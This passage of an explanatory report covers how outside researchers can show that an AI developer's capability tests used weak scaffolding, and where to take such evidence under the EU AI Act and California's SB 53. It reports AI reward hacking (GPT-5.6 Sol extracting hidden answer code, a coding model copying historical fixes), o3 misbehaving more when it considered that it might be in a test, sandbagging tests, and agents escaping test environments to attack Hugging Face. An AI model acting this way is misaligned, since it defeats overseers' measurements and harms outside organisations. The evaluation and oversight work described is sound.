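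Showing that her scaffold is better than the plain loop takes less data than showing that the model is above the threshold, because both scaffolds attempt the same tasks. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the plain loop solves 38 and her scaffold solves 58, including 25 that only her scaffold solves and 5 that only the plain loop solves. The gain is 20 points with a standard error of about 5, so the true gain is probably between 10 and 30 points. These tasks can establish that the developer's test understated the model's capabilities, even if they don't quite establish that the model is above the threshold.

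### Checking that the gain is real

The interval accounts only for chance, but cheating by the model can also make a score wrong. Cheating raised METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 6 hours to about 13, and the next generation was harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

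Counting Sol's cheating attempts as failures gives a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also believes a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. A new scaffold could raise the score partly by encouraging the model to cheat, so the researcher has to review her baseline runs as carefully as her new ones.

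Suppose reviewers find that 10 of her 58 successes were reward hacks. Counting them as failures reduces her score to 48%, while discarding those tasks gives 48 of 90, or 53%. She should publish all three figures, and claim that the model crosses the threshold only if the score stays above 50% with the hacks counted as failures. This rule may be too strict, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it could not have cheated. It would be better to repair the flawed tasks and rerun them in both scaffolds.

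Such flaws are common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an automated auditor that searches benchmarks for ways to get credit without doing the work. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. In an earlier audit, the same Berkeley team's exploits scored about 98% on GAIA, the benchmark that Starace used (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

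The Berkeley team set out to find these exploits, so its results don't show that ordinary high scores are false. But models sometimes find shortcuts without being told to. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%.

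The researcher can check a benchmark for flaws before she spends money on runs. Wang and colleagues provide a checklist of 30 questions. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated rounds of auditing and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Automatic detectors still miss some cases of hacking, so somebody has to read the logs. METR flags suspicious runs with software and manual checks, and several people then review them.

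The researcher should check separately whether leaked answers raised the scores. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks, and testing whether the model can reproduce details of a task before working on it. Memorised answers would help both scaffolds, but a new scaffold with a web browser could find answers that the plain loop could not. A prompt written by an expert who had seen the tasks could also contain hints, so the researcher should publish her prompts with the results.

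### What access a demonstration needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside evaluator's access in terms of the model, information about it, and time, and combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The table shows the parts most relevant to scaffolding and adds an ordinary customer's access for comparison.

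| Access | Model | Information about the developer's tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | The public version, after release | Whatever the developer publishes | No fixed limit |
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers before release, with a helpful-only version, raw reasoning and the option to turn off filters | Brief statements about methods and results | At least 20 business days |
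| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each output | A detailed description of methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also the model's internal activity | Full reports and logs, and the design of the developer's agent scaffolding | More than 20 business days |

A scaffold works by sending a model ordinary requests, so AL1 already gives a tester most of the model access needed to demonstrate a stronger one. Information about the developer's own scaffolding is harder to get, because its design is shared only at AL3. An evaluator could therefore have a helpful-only model and still be unable to reproduce the baseline. Charnock and colleagues note that a company can offer different levels for different kinds of access, so a developer that wants outsiders to check its elicitation could share its test scaffold without giving anyone access to the model's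 internal activity.

Evaluators have often had much less time than the table suggests. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests, so they may confirm the developer's result with much the same setup.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex, which is close to what AL1 requires for the model itself. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would benefit from the change, but the principle is fair because an outsider can't properly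 check a helpful-only model's score using a version that refuses half the tasks.

### Secret tasks, refusals and terms of use

Many dangerous-capability tests are secret, partly to keep the answers out of training data. METR keeps many of its tasks private and runs open-source models on them only through providers that retain no data. A critic who can't get the tasks can sometimes send the scaffold to someone who has them. Land did this with ARC Prize, which ran the official test on unpublished puzzles. The scaffold has to be final before the test, and the evaluator can report the score and main reasons for failure without revealing any task.

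Without a helpful-only model, the researcher has to use the public version. Charnock and colleagues warn that its safeguards can hide the model's abilities and that rate limits may prevent a tester from collecting enough results. These problems make scores too low. A score of 58% on the public version is therefore especially strong evidence of the model's ability, but the researcher can conclude little from a score of 30% with half the tasks refused.

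She should report how many attempts ended in refusal, as OpenAI also recommends. She should not drop the refused tasks and report 30 successes out of the remaining 50 as a score of 60%, because the model probably refused the tasks that looked most dangerous, and those may also be the hardest.

A provider's terms of use can prohibit some kinds of testing, and the provider can close an account whose requests look like an attack, even when the user is a researcher. The researcher should read the terms first and ask for written permission if the planned tasks might break them. Using a jailbreak to get around refusals makes a dispute with the provider more likely, and it means the result depends on the jailbreak as well as the scaffold. Choosing harmless tasks avoids most of these problems.

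### Why a failed attempt proves little

If the researcher's scaffold had scored only 40%, the developer could not have used that to prove that stronger scaffolding doesn't exist. She might have built it badly, used too small a budget or lost runs to refusals, and someone else could still do better. Small tests add to the uncertainty, because a model that solves none of 20 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 16%, by the Wilson formula.

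The model might also perform differently because it recognises the test. Apollo Research says evaluators should always assume this when they can't see inside the model. In its experiment with OpenAI's o3, which measured behaviour rather than ability, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed reasoning in which the model considered that it might be in a test.

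The evidence on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is more reassuring. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, although in 52% of samples its reasoning showed clear signs of awareness that it was being tested. A critic whose scaffold fails should therefore suspect refusals, bugs and poor design before sandbagging.

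Failed attempts are still worth publishing. If 20 researchers try and only the one who succeeds reports a result, readers can't tell a good scaffold from a lucky one. Failures by several well-funded teams using different designs would also be some evidence for the developer's position, especially if the teams had a helpful-only model and plenty of time.

### What someone without the model can show

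A person with no access to the model can still establish several of the five conditions for a successful challenge. Public records can show when a scaffold appeared, what it costs, and whether the developer could have known about it. Published comparisons can show that the scaffold works on other models. The developer's report may reveal that scores were still rising when the test ended, or that the test used a simpler scaffold than the one in the product the developer sells.

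A concerned party can also expose a weak test by comparing published results from different teams. In the RE-Bench case described earlier, METR had scored more than twice as high as Anthropic with the same model, and a reader could find this without running any tests. Such differences may have other causes, but they give the critic a specific question to ask.

The critic can also build the scaffold on an open-weight model and give it to someone who has access to the disputed model. A critic without access can't show that this particular model passes the threshold. They can conclude that the developer omitted an available scaffold, and report how many points similar models gained from it and whether a gain of that size would be enough here.

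### Harmless tasks and private disclosure

A researcher can show that a safety test was weak by using harmless tasks that need similar skills, so she shouldn't have to help make a weapon. For computer intrusion, the model could break into practice machines that she owns and has disconnected from the internet. For biology, it could find mistakes in safe, ordinary laboratory procedures. Thresholds for automated AI research are easier to study because most of the relevant tasks are normal programming work.

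The researcher also needs to check that the harmless tasks are a reasonable substitute for the dangerous test. She can run several older models on them in a plain loop and compare the results with the developer's published scores on the dangerous test. If the models that do well on one also do well on the other, the harmless tasks probably measure something relevant. This doesn't prove that a scaffold will raise scores on the dangerous test by as many points as it does on the harmless tasks. Someone with the real tasks and a helpful-only model has to establish that, and the researcher can give that person her scaffold privately.

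Publishing the scaffold makes replication easy but may help attackers. A scaffold tuned on harmless tasks will be more useful for misuse the more closely those tasks resemble dangerous ones. A general planner and checker adds little to what attackers can already download. If the scaffold contains detailed prompts for intrusion, it is better to publish the score, the cost and a general description, and to show the code only to people who need to check it.

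Logs can be dangerous too. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluation records might reveal information about specific pathogens, scaffolding methods or weaknesses in safeguards. They recommend that companies sharing such records with evaluators remove sensitive details that aren't central to the result, give high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security, or use non-disclosure agreements. The same precautions work when an outsider sends results to a company.

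The researcher can publish a cryptographic hash of the logs, a short code calculated from the files, so that she can later prove she hasn't altered them. Changing even one character in the logs would produce a different code. The hash gives her a dated public record without revealing the dangerous material, because nobody can read the logs from the code.

A non-disclosure agreement can limit what a researcher may later say. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR made no changes that it considered problematic, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. It therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR remained free to publish anything that depended only on public information. A researcher who already has results from the public version should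 deposit them before signing, and make sure the agreement states that she can still publish them.

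## Where can the evidence be taken, and how much proof is needed?

Someone with evidence of stronger scaffolding can take it to a regulator, the developer, an outside evaluator or the press. EU regulators have the strongest powers, including testing a model themselves, but an independent researcher has no formal right to complain to them about a developer's tests. In the United States, the researcher can write to a state attorney general, who doesn't have to act. A well-argued suspicion is enough to start most of these processes, but a fine requires proof that the developer broke the law.

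### Who can complain to the European Commission?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A complaint about a weak scaffold would have to rely on this article, because the Code of Practice only describes one way of complying with it.

Anyone can use the form described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but the Commission doesn't accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 through it. Those complaints go through a separate channel under Article 89(2), open only to downstream providers (companies that build an AI system on someone else's model). According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the complainant must explain why it qualifies, give reasons for the complaint, and supply enough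 information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. The Commission encourages supporting documents and keeps complaints confidential, but complainants must identify themselves.

A company that sells a coding agent built on the model would be well placed to complain, since it knows how its own scaffold performs and what it costs to run. But few such companies are likely to volunteer, because they would be telling a regulator that their product makes a model dangerous, and they depend on the developer for access to that model. The researcher in the invented case could offer her results to a willing company. She might also qualify to complain herself if she sold her scaffold in the EU as a product, though posting the code online probably isn't enough.

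People inside the industry have an easier route. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower tool for engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a developer. An engineer who knows that a model scored far higher with the company's internal scaffold than with the one in its risk report could report this anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there.

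### Alerts from the scientific panel

An independent researcher can also approach a member of the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 experts who advise the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground would matter if a developer had not treated a capable model as posing systemic risk.

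An alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons, and it can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. The Act doesn't require the panel to respond to outsiders, but Article 90 doesn't stop a member from bringing the panel a researcher's results. At least a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes if there are 60 members, must then support the alert under the rule reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

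The suspicion has to be about a risk from the model, so a poor test is not enough by itself if the model stays below the threshold with the better scaffold. A downstream provider could still complain about the test under Article 89.

When a developer hasn't disclosed its scaffold, the panel could also use *Article 91*, which lets it ask the Commission to demand information from the developer if the panel substantiates the request and needs the information for its work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries by November 2026, but mentions no qualified alert.

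### What the Commission can do

The Commission can act without a complaint or an alert. Article 91 lets it request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It could ask which scaffold and token budget a developer used, which alternatives it tried, and how those alternatives scored. The developer faces fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

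*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation.

The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) would remove most of the obstacles that outside researchers face. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, presumably including a helpful-only version if one exists. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, so the rate limits that disrupted Land's run should not be a problem. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logging where confidentiality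 requires it, which might let an expert test a private scaffold without revealing it to the developer.

Finding independent experts may be harder, because many of the evaluators with the most experience of building scaffolds work with developers. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, though such contracts don't automatically exclude the expert.

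If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer for safeguards under Article 93. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission block a model from the market before formal proceedings begin. To do so, it needs a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination.

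Before fining a developer, the Commission must open proceedings, notify the developer of its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a downstream provider's complaint started the proceedings, the Commission must hear that provider's views before closing them without a decision against the developer. It can reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, as they might when someone publishes a much better scaffold.

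### How the EU has used these powers

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some of the requests asked about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release, which are reasonable places to look for weak elicitation.

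The AI Office then turned to incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In one case in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. The office asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them took place in Europe, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments as a result.

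On 4 December, Bloomberg News reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month. This account comes from *Bloomberg* (2026), the Greek outlet Newpost's version of a Reuters story.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A complaint about a released model would avoid this dispute.

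These inquiries concern agents that got out of control, not tests that used a weak scaffold. Nobody yet knows how strictly the Commission will interpret "state of the art" when it judges a scaffold.

### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, used mainly public documents to accuse OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

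OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the framework required these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that its internal experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

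The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less capable model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, also thought the documents were clear.

The complaint raises a question about wording and a question about capability, and stronger scaffolding matters only to the second. OpenAI's defence depends on its claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks long-range autonomy. If a researcher had shown that the model could work independently for long periods in a public scaffold, the defence would have been much weaker, even on OpenAI's own reading of the framework. The earlier model's benchmark scores that The Midas Project cites are a good reason to test further, but they don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability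 OpenAI meant.

OpenAI answered the complaint publicly and in detail within days of the model's release, which is a real achievement for a small group without special access. The complaint's legal effect is unknown. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, observed that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. A complaint about scaffolding therefore has to cite a specific promise by the company, such as a commitment to match what attackers could do.

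### State attorneys general and whistleblowers

Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation, but an outside researcher can write to the office. The law's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly reported 38%, and had no reason to know of a better scaffold, probably would not violate the ban.

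SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They need "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, but they don't have to be proved right. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel.

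New York's RAISE Act also relies on the state's attorney general to bring cases. Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. An auditor who can see a developer's test records could compare its scaffold with those on sale at the time, which few critics can do. The usefulness of the audits will depend on whether auditors examine the quality of the tests or only check that the developer followed its own procedures.

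Attorneys general can also ask questions without suing. In August 2026, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cites reports from Reuters and Tom's Hardware. If a reputable newspaper covers a researcher's findings, the researcher may therefore get an official's attention without filing anything.

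### Developers, outside evaluators and the press

The developer is best equipped to check the evidence, because it has the original tasks, a helpful-only model and the logs of its first test. It could run the researcher's scaffold within days. But it also has the most to lose from the result, and an outsider usually has no right to an answer. Employees may have more influence. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report suspected breaches to the officer responsible for the policy.

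An outside evaluator such as METR or AISI has less of a conflict of interest than the developer and can check whether the gain is real. It may already have access to the model. But it can't force the developer to cooperate, and a confidentiality agreement may limit what it can publish. Before sending her scaffold to an evaluator, a researcher may want to ask whether she will be told the result.

Anyone can publish evidence, with no minimum level of proof. Published evidence can also reach regulators. Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. But any mistakes become public too, as when a blogger wrongly claimed that METR had never tested models in commercial agents. It is usually sensible to give the developer a short, fixed time to reply before publishing.

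### How much proof is enough?

The table matches each standard with evidence that could plausibly meet it. No authority has ruled on how these standards apply to scaffolding, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Action | Standard | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The panel alerts the AI Office | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk | The scaffold beats the developer's setup on this model in a similar test, and the gain could take it past the threshold |
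| A downstream provider complains | A reasoned complaint with enough information to assess | The developer's report, and proof that a clearly better scaffold was on sale when it ran the test |
| A developer updates its risk report under the EU Code | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that its case is materially undermined | A gain on this model that uses up the safety margin |
| A safety employee reports under SB 53 | "Reasonable cause to believe" there is a violation or a serious danger | Internal records of a higher score that the company left out of its report |
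| The Commission blocks a model urgently | A prima facie infringement and a risk of serious damage | An independently reproduced result past the threshold, on the version the public can use |
| The Commission imposes a fine | A finding that the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently | Records of the developer's test, and of what it knew or should have known about better scaffolds |

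An advertisement for a better scaffold would meet none of these standards, but it could prompt the Commission to ask a developer whether it had tried the product. Results on other models might support a downstream provider's complaint, because that complaint is about how the developer ran its test. They would be weaker evidence for an alert from the panel, since gains vary so much between models.

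If a developer ignored a much better commercial agent when testing a model, the Commission might find that the test was not state of the art, even if the model is safely below the threshold. An unforeseeable scaffold that appears after release could give the panel reason to suspect a risk, but it would not make the developer's original testing negligent.

The researcher's later result in the invented case, 58 successes in 100 tasks, gave about a 94% probability that the model's true success rate was above 50%. If the tasks measured the danger well and she had ruled out reward hacking, this result should be enough for the panel to suspect a risk. It would also exceed the usual standard in American civil cases, which is that a claim is more likely true than not. But an attorney general would have to prove a broken promise or a misleading statement, and a high score proves neither. The most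 useful evidence for that would be the developer's published framework and a record of the scaffolds it chose not to try.
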